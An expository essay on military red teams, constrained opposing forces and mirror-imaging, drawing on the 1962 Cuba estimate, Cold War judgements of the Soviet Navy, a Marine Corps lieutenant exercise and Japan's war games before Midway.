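# Mirror-imaging and constrained red teams in military exercises and testing

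## Opposing forces, red teams and mirror-imaging: what the terms mean

Armed forces cannot practise on their real enemies, so they use stand-ins. An opposing force (OPFOR) is the group that plays the enemy in an exercise, experiment or test. It may be a permanent unit with its own vehicles and tactics, or three officers at a map table. A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan, concept or system, either by attacking its underlying assumptions or by playing the enemy. By convention, Blue is the side being trained or tested, and Red is the side that plays its enemy.

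What Blue learns depends a good deal on how Red behaves, and Red is seldom free to behave as a real enemy would. Organisers restrict what it may do, sometimes for sound reasons and sometimes to protect a preferred result. The people who design or play Red also tend to assume that the enemy weighs risks and chooses aims much as they would, a habit intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. The best-known dispute over limits on Red concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise whose Red commander objected that the controllers had overruled him.

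### A river crossing

Suppose an army wants a brigade to practise taking a bridge. Blue is the brigade, some 3,000 soldiers with 48 hours to cross a river and hold the far bank. Red is a battalion of 500, dug in around the bridge. A third group, the white cell, runs the event. Its members set the starting positions, follow both sides' orders, decide who has been hit, and can overrule either commander. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), compiled at a red-teaming centre of the University at Albany, describes the white cell's members as "coordinators or facilitators", which understates their power, since they can also return soldiers ruled dead to the exercise.

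In the first hour, Red's commander blows up the bridge instead of defending it. In free play, each side chooses its own actions and the results stand, so Blue must find boats, find another crossing, or fail. But Blue's brigade came to practise attacking over a bridge and brought no boats. The white cell might therefore have decided beforehand that the bridge would survive whatever Red did. This would be scripting, which means fixing in advance an action or result that free play would otherwise decide.

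The same roles exist in a war game, where no troops move. CART defines a war game as a simulation in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. A script prevents this wherever it fixes an event or decision in advance.

### Three jobs under one name

Whether Red's commander was right to destroy the bridge depends on the job he had.

A Red player may be there to portray a particular enemy as faithfully as the evidence allows, in which case the cleverest move is often the wrong one. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, many analysts predicted that Saddam Hussein would burn the oil fields and flood the south. He did neither. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's school for red teamers, includes an extract from a US Joint Forces Command study of his decisions. According to the study, Saddam expected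 his regime to survive the war, feared an internal revolt more than American tanks, and wanted the bridges intact so that his own troops could cross them to put down a revolt. A Red player portraying him faithfully would have left the bridges standing, for a reason that few Blue officers would have guessed.

A Red commander may instead be ordered to beat Blue by any means that physics and money permit. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, describes a long-running example. Since the early 1970s, a US Navy programme has looked for weaknesses in American ballistic-missile submarines that an enemy could exploit. Its staff reason from physical principles and operational realities and leave cultural differences aside, so they do not need to know how a Soviet admiral thinks. The drawback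 is that they may worry about attacks that no enemy intends to mount.

The remaining job is to attack the assumptions behind a plan, such as whether Blue needs a particular bridge or whether the allied division that is supposed to follow across it will arrive. This needs no enemy player. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) writes that a war game tests a plan against the enemy's actions, while red teaming tests its premises. A plan can do well in the game while resting on a false belief about, say, a partner's army. Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. By her account, the team doubted two premises of the command's plans, that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad lasted until the end of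 2024. The team was right in both cases, and although Gerber gives no count of the times it was wrong, they show a kind of error that no Red player at a map table would have exposed.

Writers use these terms differently, which causes much of the confusion. The Defense Science Board groups faithful players and unrestricted attackers as "surrogate adversaries", and treats devil's advocates and senior advisory boards as separate types of red team. Gerber keeps "red cell" for those who emulate the enemy, and the British *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) likewise has separate guidance for red teams and red cells. The *Red Teaming Handbook* of the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies counts threat emulation among a red team's tasks but leaves teaching it to the Army's intelligence school. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) uses "devil's advocate",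 elsewhere a name for someone who challenges assumptions, for a small group of unrestricted attackers told to plan a terrorist attack on its own side's facility.

Some definitions combine two requirements. In *Red Teaming*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sandoz (2001) says that Red should act in keeping with a potential adversary's world view and also adapt constantly to what Blue does. These requirements are compatible if the adversary is flexible, but they conflict if it is rigid, and then somebody has to choose between them.

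### What the event is meant to find out

A training exercise is meant to make a unit better at a task and to test whether it can do it. Limits on Red are easiest to defend in this setting. If Red blows up a bridge the brigade needs in the first hour, 3,000 people spend two days waiting instead of training. Safety rules out real mines and some night flying, the budget limits how many vehicles Red gets, and the brigade has the training area for only 48 hours. Red doesn't always have to resemble a real enemy, either. A US Army newsletter on the APAN site separates the Army's generic opposing-force manuals, which suit events that test proficiency at set tasks, from its manuals on particular foreign armies, which suit rehearsals for a mission where success depends on knowing that army.

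An experiment tests whether an idea would work if the force adopted it, and a defeat for Blue can be its most useful result. Sandoz led Red in J9901, US Joint Forces Command's first joint experiment, held in 1999 and 2000. In a scenario set around 2015, Blue tried out new ways to find and destroy mobile missile launchers, and Red had to develop the future missile force, including its countermeasures. Sandoz insists that such a Red is "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary", because otherwise the event merely validates Blue's concept.

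There is still a case for restraining Red. In a letter at the front of that paper, Ted Gold, who directed the programme behind J9901, warns that facing the most formidable opponent too early can stifle good ideas, and warns equally against waiting too long. The Defense Science Board gives the same warning two years later, though Gold co-chaired the task force that wrote it, so this is not independent confirmation. The argument seems right, but it justifies a weak Red only in the early rounds, and only if a strong one follows.

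An operational test is a trial of a weapon by typical users under conditions meant to resemble combat. Its organisers need repeated trials under similar conditions, because if Red keeps changing its tactics, nobody can tell whether a change in the hit rate came from the weapon or from Red. They therefore have good reason to hold Red steady, but they may choose the wrong version of Red. Sandoz distinguishes the evidentiary threat (what intelligence has documented), the technically feasible threat (what an opponent could build or buy) and the adaptive threat (how an opponent might change its ways in response), and observes that the official threat behind most weapons purchases is usually just the evidentiary one. His example of adaptation is Kosovo, where Serb forces put out decoys and used their air defences only intermittently. This preserved the defences and kept NATO aircraft at heights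 from which they bombed less accurately. A count of Serb missile launchers would not have predicted these tactics, and a test based on that count would have left them out.

So the same limit can be harmless in one event and invalidate another. Guaranteeing that the bridge stays usable is sensible when a brigade is learning to cross it, but if the army is deciding whether to buy boats, the guarantee determines the answer in advance.

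### How Red gets limited

In the river exercise, the limits could take these forms:

- Forbidden actions: the white cell bars Red from destroying the bridge.
- Prescribed actions: Red must counterattack down the north road at noon on the second day, so that Blue can practise meeting it.
- Capabilities withheld: the real enemy has radio jammers, and Red gets none, because they would disturb civilian traffic nearby.
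- Results reversed: Red's ambush wipes out Blue's lead company, and the white cell puts the company back in play next morning.
- Information leaked to Blue: Blue's staff read in the exercise timetable where Red's reserve is waiting.
- Doctrine imposed as character: Red's commander must wait for orders from above before he moves, because a manual describes enemy officers as people who wait for orders.

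The last of these is the hardest to spot. Doctrine is a military's published or taught way of fighting, and it is a reasonable place to start when studying an enemy. It becomes a limit when the organisers treat the manual as a description of the enemy's character and mark any departure from it as unrealistic. Heuer argues in another chapter of his book, *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), that people overestimate how far other countries follow a coherent, coordinated plan. A Red that always follows its manual is therefore probably more consistent than the army it represents.

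None of these limits is dishonest in itself, but it is a mistake to later use the result as evidence about something the limit had fixed. Blue's commander can truthfully report that the brigade crossed the bridge within 48 hours, but he can't conclude that it could do so in a war, because the white cell had guaranteed him the bridge.

### Mirror-imaging

In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. His book grew out of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The telltale phrase is "if I were running the Indian Government". India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised American intelligence, which, in Heuer's account, had wrongly assumed that fear of US economic sanctions would hold the new government back. In 1977, many analysts,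 especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss evidence of an apparent South African nuclear test site, reasoning that the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

Heuer does not think analysts can always avoid mirror-imaging. When they have no insight into the other side's thinking, it may be their only option, and he says they should then put little confidence in the result. A 1981 article in the *Air University Review*, *Mirror Imaging, Mahan, and Soviet Air Power*, describes the same pattern in Western analysis of the Soviet Union. Lacking evidence about a closed society, analysts started from the one society they knew and assumed that Soviet institutions did the same work as their Western counterparts for the same reasons.

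Better information does not reliably correct mirror-imaging. Heuer reports a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of preparations contradicted the analysts' assumptions about what the enemy wanted, the analysts kept their assumptions. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often analysts were right to discount such reports. It does show that these assumptions can survive much contrary evidence.

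The other classic account is *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* by Booth (1979), a strategist who thought his whole profession had the problem. The book uses "ethnocentrism" in three related senses: a group's feeling that it is the centre of things and superior to others; a fault of method, in which researchers project their own frame of reference onto another society; and being culture-bound, or unable to set one's own attitudes aside and imagine the world from inside another group. Mirror-imaging is closest to the fault of method. The feeling of superiority leads to a different mistake, portraying the enemy as too slow or too stupid. A Red can therefore resemble its makers too closely or caricature foreigners, and correcting one fault can introduce the other. As a precaution, Booth writes of national tendencies but refuses to explain every individual by them.

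Booth also considers "rational Strategic Man", the all-purpose calculating actor of strategic theory, a dangerous distortion. Even a Red built as a generic rational player depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a gain, what counts as a loss and how much loss is too much, and the designers' own judgements are the easiest to use. Booth's remedy is cultural relativism, the effort to see others as they see themselves, though he admits that no observer manages it completely.

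Heuer's more practical remedy for mirror-imaging is role-playing. He argues that merely imagining how a foreign leader will react is too weak, and that people have to act the part in a group, with others acting other parts. A useful political game of this sort can take a single day. War games are therefore supposed to counter mirror-imaging, but they fail to do so if Red's players mirror-image too. The Defense Science Board lists this among the common failures of surrogate adversaries, describing a red team that mirrors its own side instead of capturing the adversary's culture.

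### A belief and a rule

Scripting is a rule and mirror-imaging is a belief, and either can occur without the other. In the river exercise, the white cell may know that the real enemy would blow up the bridge but forbid Red to do so because the brigade needs the practice. This is scripting without mirror-imaging. If there were no rules, mirror-imaging could still occur. Red's commander is an officer of the same army as Blue, trained to keep bridges intact for his own counterattack, so it might never occur to him to destroy this one. Blue would then go home with a false idea of how the enemy would defend the river, even though the white cell never intervened. The two overlap when Red is required to follow a supposed enemy doctrine, because someone's belief about the enemy has then become a rule.

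An outsider can also find a rule that constrains Red more easily than a mirror-imaged belief about the enemy. Someone made the rule and usually wrote it down, so a critic can ask who wanted it and why, and the organisers can run the event again without it. The belief is harder to spot because the log of a free-play game with a mirror-imaged Red looks much like the log of a game with a well-informed one. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies teaches its students to keep Blue's view of Red separate from Red's view of itself, but they need evidence from the enemy's side to compare the two. There may be very little of it if the enemy's government is closed or the enemy has not fought for decades.

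## Misjudging an adversary by one's own logic: Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet Navy

In September 1962 American intelligence agencies made a formal prediction about Soviet behaviour, and within four weeks evidence showed that it was wrong. The case is unusually useful because analysts rarely get to compare their picture of an adversary with what the adversary was doing at the time. The estimators had no script and were free to reach any judgement.

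CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), dated 19 September, was Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, an agreed judgement of all the US intelligence agencies. Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted such estimates and was responsible for this one. Since mid-July, about 70 ships had brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment to Cuba, three to four times as much as in the first half of the year. President Kennedy had twice publicly warned against putting offensive weapons there, and the agencies had to judge whether Moscow would do so anyway.

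### Why the estimators discounted the missiles

Their argument ran roughly as follows.

1. Moscow values Cuba mainly as a political asset, so the purpose of the build-up is to keep Fidel Castro's government in power against an American attempt to overthrow it.
2. The deliveries fit that purpose, since they mostly strengthen air and coastal defence.
3. Soviet leaders recognise that an offensive base might provoke the very intervention they want to deter.
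4. They may be tempted by weapons of a more ambiguous kind, such as light bombers, submarines or short-range missiles, if they think Washington will tolerate them.
5. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles would bring Moscow considerable military advantage, but basing them in Cuba would break with Soviet practice and require a far greater appetite for risk than Moscow had shown. Even a submarine base is more likely.

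The body of the estimate gave further reasons, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution (2012): the Soviets had never put such weapons even in their satellite countries, missiles in Cuba would be hard to command and control and would need a "conspicuously larger" number of Soviet personnel, and Moscow would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction.

The estimators did consider the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to a cable to John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, catalogued as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* (1962), they thought missiles were unlikely unless Soviet policy changed radically, and they saw no sign that it had. Khrushchev had already decided in May or June to send the missiles, and an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the sites on 14 October.

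Two of the estimate's supporting claims were also wrong. It put Soviet military personnel in Cuba at about 4,000, but the Hoover essay, drawing on Soviet archives, reports that there were 41,900. The large force that was supposed to give a missile base away was already on the island, and American intelligence did not learn its full size for another 25 years. The estimate was also wrong about Soviet precedent, because Moscow had briefly deployed nuclear missiles to East Germany in 1959. An American working group had suspected something of the kind by January 1961, but its conclusion never reached the Cuba estimate.

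### Kent's defence

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, a classified article for the CIA's professional journal, conceded that the estimate "came down on the wrong side" but denied that his analysts had ignored evidence. The CIA's Inspector General later picked out eight reports that could be related to offensive weapons, from more than a thousand that observers in Cuba had made over six months. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have "stopped the clock", and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

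Without direct evidence, the analysts reviewed how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier Cold War crises. They also considered how angry Americans were about a Communist government in Cuba, and "estimated that the Soviets must be aware of these American attitudes". Everything in the pattern of Soviet policy led them to conclude that Moscow would not take such a risk, especially in Cuba.

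People remember the article for Kent's claim that estimators can predict a foreign leader who is sane, must consult advisers, understands his country's traditional interests and is well informed. When a leader departs violently from normal behaviour in a way that looks suicidal, Kent wrote, they will probably misjudge him every time. He said his analysts missed the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He also found some vindication in the outcome, since the United States reacted as strongly as they had expected, which showed that they had been right about the American mood when Khrushchev was wrong.

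He had no patience with critics who told him to see the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that doing so was the first rule of the trade and the reason intelligence services hire people who have spent years studying one country. He was equally scathing about red teams. One intelligence service had assembled a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists, and its members were soon producing "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. This is a good objection to a Red built from doctrine, which portrays an ideology instead of the particular people in charge. It doesn't apply to role-players asked to look for a plan that would make the missiles worth the risk.

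Kent came close to describing such a plan. His analysts had understood that Moscow wanted to deter an invasion, but he wrote that they "did not go on to argue" that it might try to strengthen the deterrent with long-range missiles and still call them defensive.

### A Russian-speaking Western rational actor

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply in the same journal, concentrates on that gap. Khrushchev calculated that the missiles, once operational, would stop the United States from acting when it found out. This removes the contradiction in step 3 of the estimate, because an offensive base that would provoke intervention if Washington discovered it half-built might prevent intervention if discovered finished. Smith also objects that the estimators never examined their assumption that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. He writes that their model of the Soviet decision-maker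 was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who chose with a good understanding of American public opinion.

Kent had guessed that Khrushchev saw American resolve softening after the failed Bay of Pigs landing and the building of the Berlin Wall. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev instead thought the United States was aggressive and feared losing Cuba to an invasion. If Smith is right, the estimators had Khrushchev's motive largely correct from the start but misjudged the means he would choose. It is also less obvious, then, that deploying the missiles was a mistake, because although withdrawing them was a public humiliation, Khrushchev got an American pledge not to invade Cuba in return.

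The estimate was only partly mirror-imaging. Its inference from past Soviet caution was based on evidence about the adversary, and it failed partly because the record was incomplete (East Germany) and partly because past caution is weak evidence of how a leader will handle a new problem. But the estimate also depended on Moscow reading the American mood as accurately as Americans did, and there the estimators assumed the Soviets knew what they themselves knew. Kent's list of conditions includes a well-informed leader, and he later suspected that this was the condition that had failed. He wondered whether the Kremlin trusted stolen documents over its own ambassador's reports. This was an excellent question about how Soviet leaders differed from American ones, but he asked it two years too late to help the estimate.

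I don't think a better-examined estimate would necessarily have predicted the missiles, and Smith himself calls that debatable. But the estimate could have stated openly that its judgement depended on Moscow understanding American anger, and what readers should look for if Moscow misunderstood it. Kent objected to this sort of hedging because policymakers tire of worst cases. They do, but naming the assumption behind a judgement is a much smaller thing than listing every disaster.

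The Hoover essay offers another explanation, compatible with this one. Four estimates between January and September 1962 had reached reassuring conclusions, and changing course meant persuading every agency to abandon what it had already signed. McCone believed that missiles were coming because he thought the new anti-aircraft sites had to be guarding something. He argued this to Kennedy's advisers and sent cables from his honeymoon in Europe, but no dissent of his appears in the estimate, because dissenting footnotes were for disagreements about evidence and he had only a hypothesis. The essay describes its organisational evidence as preliminary. McCone also saw Soviet aggression everywhere and was often wrong, and he may not have escaped mirror-imaging himself. He reached the right answer by asking what one would bother to defend with such expensive weapons, which is also reasoning from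 one's own habits.

It is hard to establish how often such reasoning succeeds, and one famous failure can't settle the question. Kent says that estimates had correctly "called the turn" in hundreds of cases, but he gives no tally. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of his career, concludes that his office was often wrong and that his hope of a science of prediction was hubris.

### The navy that was expected in the Atlantic

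The US Navy's misjudgement of the Soviet Navy lasted far longer than the one over Cuba, and no photograph exposed it. For much of the Cold War, American planners expected Soviet submarines to enter the Atlantic in large numbers at the start of a war and attack the convoys carrying troops and supplies to Europe. Germany had done this in both world wars. The Soviet Union had hundreds of submarines, and the Western alliance could not fight for long in Europe without those sea lanes. An American admiral in Moscow's place would readily have chosen the same target.

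Some analysts got a different answer by reading what Soviet officers wrote. Robert Herrick, a former US naval officer, argued in *Soviet Naval Strategy* (1968) that the Soviet Navy's outlook was basically defensive. The case became stronger in 1972 and 1973, when Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the navy's commander-in-chief, published a long series of articles on navies in war and peace in the navy's journal. James McConnell of the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, took the articles to mean that Moscow would hold its missile submarines back from the first nuclear exchange, as a reserve for bargaining or ending the war on better terms. The rest of the fleet would have to protect them.

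Longer-range missiles made this feasible at about the same time. Earlier Soviet missile submarines had to cross the ocean to bring American cities within range. The Delta class, which entered service in the early 1970s, carried a missile that could reach the United States from the Barents Sea, off the Soviet Union's northern coast. A navy with such submarines has good reason to keep them in defended home waters, which Western analysts called bastions. It also has good reason to use its attack submarines, surface ships and aircraft to keep intruders out, which would leave few to attack the convoys.

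An adversary's journals can mislead because he may be writing for effect. Gorshkov's Western readers disagreed about whether he was announcing settled policy or lobbying the Soviet leadership for a larger role and budget. Planners also had good reason to keep preparing for the worst, since the submarines could still have gone to the Atlantic regardless of what was published. The published evidence alone did not win the argument inside the US Navy.

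Secret intelligence had much more effect. *The Admirals' Advantage* (2005), a history of American naval intelligence by Christopher Ford and David Rosenberg, describes how new sources, still largely classified, gave the Navy's leaders an inside view of Soviet naval thinking around the turn of the 1980s. The national estimate *Soviet Naval Strategy and Programs through the 1990s*, since declassified, listed protecting the missile submarines and defending the homeland from seaborne attack among the Soviet Navy's first wartime tasks, and treated attacks on the sea lanes as secondary. McConnell and others had been drawing similar conclusions from published texts for years.

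If Red sends its submarines into the Atlantic in a war game, Blue learns to escort convoys and hunt submarines in mid-ocean. If Red keeps them at home, Blue's escorts have little to do, and the interesting question is whether Blue should go north and threaten the bastions. John Hattendorf's history for the Naval War College, *The Evolution of the U.S. Navy's Maritime Strategy, 1977–1986* (2004), traces how officers worked this out, partly in games at the college in Newport, Rhode Island. The college began an annual Global War Game in 1979, and from 1981 its Strategic Studies Group, made up of selected officers, developed plans for using the fleet far forward.

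The result was the Maritime Strategy, which Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, published in unclassified form in 1986. Under it, American forces would move early into waters near the Soviet Union and attack Soviet submarines, including those carrying ballistic missiles. The threat would keep the Soviet fleet defending its bastions and away from the convoys, and would give Moscow a reason to stop fighting as its nuclear reserve shrank.

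The new strategy rested on a much better account of where the Soviet Navy would be, but that last step still depended on guessing how frightened leaders in Moscow would interpret the loss of their submarines. Watkins thought Moscow was oriented towards land warfare and so was unlikely to escalate to nuclear weapons solely because of actions at sea. Barry Posen, a political scientist, had already warned in a 1982 article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, that Soviet leaders might mistake conventional attacks on their missile submarines for the start of an attempt to disarm them. No war ever tested the strategy's guess about Moscow's reaction, or its picture of the bastions. The evidence for that picture is strong, since writings, missile ranges and secret sources all pointed the same way, but it is weaker than the U-2 photographs of Cuba. The charge that American estimators assumed Moscow shared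 their logic also motivated Team B, the outside panel that challenged the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976.

### Twenty-three lieutenants

Kent's analysts and the Navy's planners can't redo their work under different instructions, but a small US Marine Corps exercise came closer to such a test. Junior officers at The Basic School in Quantico, Virginia, learn to write down the enemy's most likely course of action (EMLCOA) by "turning the map around" and asking what they would do in the enemy's place. In *EMLCOA 2.0*, a *Marine Corps Gazette* article, Scribner and Terhune argue that this method leads officers to imagine an enemy who behaves like a Marine.

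They gave 23 second lieutenants who had been trained in it a short tactical problem on paper, in which a Marine platoon had to get past a guerrilla squad in country with two bridges and a swamp. At least three-quarters of the lieutenants gave each main element of the common answer, which was that the guerrillas would dig in as a single unit near the top of a hill overlooking the northern bridge, keep a quarter of their men on alert, and withdraw once a quarter had become casualties. Only two answers departed from this pattern, and only slightly, by having the guerrillas send out patrols.

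Scribner and Terhune trace these details to the classroom. Marines learn to employ a squad as a single unit and to keep a quarter of it on alert while the rest sleep. The casualty threshold matches the lieutenants' own evacuation exercises, in which about four wounded men halt a mission because the others have to carry them. Every lieutenant had also chosen his plan of attack before he described the enemy, and his description put the enemy where that plan would work best.

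The same lieutenants then repeated the problem, this time writing in the first person as the guerrilla leader. They listed how he saw his own unit and the Marines, then planned to make the Marines fail in the most unpredictable way they could think of. Almost all of them now blew up the northern bridge at once. Some destroyed both bridges and then ambushed or mined possible helicopter landing sites. Others split the squad into small teams and attacked through the swamp.

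The first round is fairly persuasive about its narrow point, because the shared answers match particular rules the lieutenants had learned, down to the percentages. The terrain may account for some of the agreement, since there were only two crossings and one obvious hill. The second round supports much less. It had no comparison group, everyone had already worked through the same problem once, and the instructions demanded unpredictability, so varied answers were almost guaranteed. Scribner and Terhune collected the results from the lieutenants' spoken briefings, and they had revised the procedure after earlier versions failed in their focus groups.

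The guerrillas were also invented, so neither set of answers could be checked against a real enemy. The exercise can show that the lieutenants changed their minds, but not that they came closer to the truth. Even their revised answers were only their own ideas of what a clever guerrilla would do. A real guerrilla leader might want the northern bridge intact for his own supplies, or lack the explosives to destroy it. Scribner and Terhune accept that their procedure tends to merge the enemy's most likely action with his most dangerous one, arguing that anyone fighting for his life will do his utmost to win. Kent had warned against this kind of worst-case estimate.

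## Japan's war games before the Battle of Midway, 1942

The enemy in the Japanese navy's war games of May 1942 was real, unlike the guerrillas at Quantico. A month later the navy fought the US fleet at Midway, a small American atoll in the central Pacific, and lost all four of the large aircraft carriers it sent. In the popular version of the story, the games showed that the defeat was coming, and an admiral cheated to hide it. Some of this is probably true, but the evidence is thin, and the cheating probably did less harm than an assumption about when the US fleet would leave port.

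### The plan and the games

The Demobilization Bureau's *Japanese Monograph No. 93* describes the plan. Former officers compiled it after the war, partly from memory, because bombing and fire had destroyed most of the records in Tokyo. The Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval force under Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, aimed to capture Midway and destroy the American fleet that would come out to defend it. Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi's carriers would bomb the atoll two days before the landing, then wait to the north or north-east for the Americans. Submarines would wait for them between Hawaii and Midway.

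The senior commanders played through the campaign from 1 to 4 May aboard Yamamoto's flagship, the battleship *Yamato*. Their navy had long used war games to plan campaigns, a practice it learned from German officers in the late nineteenth century, as Wong recounts in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. In these games, the Japanese fleet was Blue and the Americans were Red. The name of the officer who played the Americans is lost, according to *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) by Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, Yamamoto's chief of staff, ran the games and acted as chief umpire, so the staff that had written the plan also judged whether it worked.

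The famous account of the games comes from Fuchida and Okumiya's *Midway, the battle that doomed Japan* (1955). In the game, American aircraft based on Midway bombed Nagumo's carriers while his own aircraft were away attacking the atoll. An umpire threw dice and ruled nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so the *Kaga* still sank but the *Akagi* was only slightly damaged. When play moved on to the invasions of New Caledonia and Fiji, the *Kaga* was back in the fleet. Fuchida and Okumiya add that rulings on air combat were also changed, "always in favor of the Japanese forces", and that every operation as far as Hawaii succeeded without the slightest difficulty.

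### Who saw it happen

Doane treats Fuchida Mitsuo, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and commanded the *Akagi*'s air group, as the only eyewitness who wrote about the incident. But Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya Masatake, was there as well. Their passage on the incident names Okumiya as the umpire who threw the dice, and is quoted at length in Naval Wargames' *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's series of blog posts. The nine hits are more credible because Okumiya was describing his own ruling. Still, the two men gave a single joint account, first published in Japanese nine years after the event.

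Fuchida is also unreliable on other points. He claimed that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a strike when the American dive-bombers arrived. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005) went beyond survivors' recollections, as Wargame Space (2014) explains, and used Japanese records to show that the strike aircraft were still in their hangars. Fuchida also falsely claimed to have attended the surrender ceremony on the USS *Missouri*. His book was written for a public angry with its wartime leaders, and Ugaki, who died on a suicide flight in August 1945, could not reply. Naval Wargames suspects that Yamamoto's admirers shifted some of the blame for Midway onto Ugaki, his chief of staff, but concedes that this may also be folklore.

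Ugaki, the man accused of rigging the games, kept a diary that runs from October 1941 to August 1945 and was published in English as *Fading Victory*. It would be the obvious place to look for confirmation, but the Naval War College Museum knows of no account that corroborates Fuchida's story of the overruling. An omission from the diary would not clear Ugaki, because a chief umpire who thought he was correcting a freak dice roll had little reason to write it down.

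Another story is more damaging and has even weaker support. In *Shattered Sword*, the games open with a round in which the American carriers put to sea early and hit three Japanese carriers, and the umpires rule the attack impossible. Naval Wargames traced this to a 1946 pamphlet by Chihaya Masataka, a former naval officer bitterly critical of his service, who reported it second-hand, named no source and did not say in which game it happened. Parshall and Tully placed it in the first round themselves. Chihaya later translated Ugaki's diary, and the same two American editors published both texts, so few people handled the English-language record. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the US Navy's official overview of the battle, the officer playing the Americans "did exactly what Nimitz did", the umpire calls it impossible, and the lost Japanese ships return. This version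 combines Chihaya's carrier attack with Okumiya's dice throw, which neither man did.

The dates, the place and Ugaki's role are not in dispute. Fuchida and Okumiya's book is the only source for the reduction from nine hits to three and the return of the *Kaga*, and the "impossible" ruling rests on Chihaya's hearsay. There is better evidence that participants in the May games discussed what Nagumo would do if American carriers appeared. Fuchida and Okumiya report the discussion, and the historian Gordon Prange obtained further details from Genda Minoru, Nagumo's air staff officer, who had taken part.

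### Bombers from the atoll and carriers at sea

If the story of the nine hits is true, Ugaki may well have been right. High-flying bombers of that period could seldom hit a moving ship. During the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs on Nagumo's carriers, and all of them missed. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006), by the chairman of the US Naval War College's war-gaming department, calls the Japanese umpires "perfectly justified" in throwing out such an improbable result.

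This defence assumes that the bombers in the game flew level. Fuchida and Okumiya mention only land-based aircraft, but the assumption is reasonable, because the Demobilization Bureau's monograph puts Midway's air strength at about 24 patrol seaplanes, 12 Army bombers and 20 fighters, possibly double that, with no dive-bombers. Nine hits from a dozen level bombers would have been extraordinary. But nobody recorded Ugaki's reason for the change. Fuchida and Okumiya call it arbitrary, and later writers supplied the argument about the accuracy of level bombing. If rulings were always changed in Japan's favour, as Fuchida and Okumiya allege, bad dice cannot be the whole explanation, since dice also produce freak results that favour Blue.

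Japan's plan needed the Americans to be bold enough to come out and fight, but only after Midway had been attacked. According to Prange, the American fleet did not come out at all in the games of early May, which worried Genda because it was so unlike the Americans. The players seem to have given Red the behaviour their plan required rather than mirror-imaged, since a Japanese admiral in the same position would hardly have stayed in port. Doane notes that many senior Japanese commanders thought Americans lacked fighting spirit, which is closer to the sense of superiority that Booth described than to mirror-imaging.

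In the actual battle, the American carriers were already waiting north-east of Midway when Nagumo attacked. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, knew roughly where and when to expect him from decoded Japanese signals. Red's player could not have known this, but he could have tested the possibility if he had been free to send his carriers to sea on suspicion before the attack and see whether Japanese searches found them.

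The dice ruling had little to do with the danger from American carriers. If Ugaki had let the nine hits stand, his officers would have learned to fear bombers from the atoll. According to Cox's *H-006-4* (2017), those bombers, the Marine dive-bombers and the torpedo aircraft failed to score a single hit on the morning of 4 June before 10.20, when dive-bombers from the American carriers arrived and wrecked three of Nagumo's four carriers within minutes. They destroyed the fourth that afternoon.

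### What the players found

During the games, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed Nagumo while his aircraft were busy over Midway. In Prange's version, Ugaki himself was concerned that Nagumo's staff had no good answer. Genda boasted in reply that one touch of an armoured sleeve would deal with the Americans, but gave no details.

Rubel thinks the staff ignored the question because admitting that a fleet might already be there meant giving up surprise, on which the whole plan depended. That goes slightly too far. Naval Wargames points out that Nagumo had orders to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships in case American carriers appeared. This was a sensible precaution, but it was useful only if he found the carriers in time. Rubel's stronger complaint is that nobody added searches in the area from which the ambush would come. On the morning of the battle,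 Nagumo ordered the reserve aircraft rearmed for another attack on Midway, and then a scout plane reported American ships.

The staff played again in late May, finishing on the 25th according to *Shattered Sword*. By then the Battle of the Coral Sea had put two of Japan's large carriers out of the operation. This time the American carriers came out, and Blue sank both of them but lost one of its own and had two more damaged. There is no report that Ugaki or anyone else altered this result, although such losses would have wrecked the timetable for the operations planned for July. Popular accounts of a rigged game usually omit this round.

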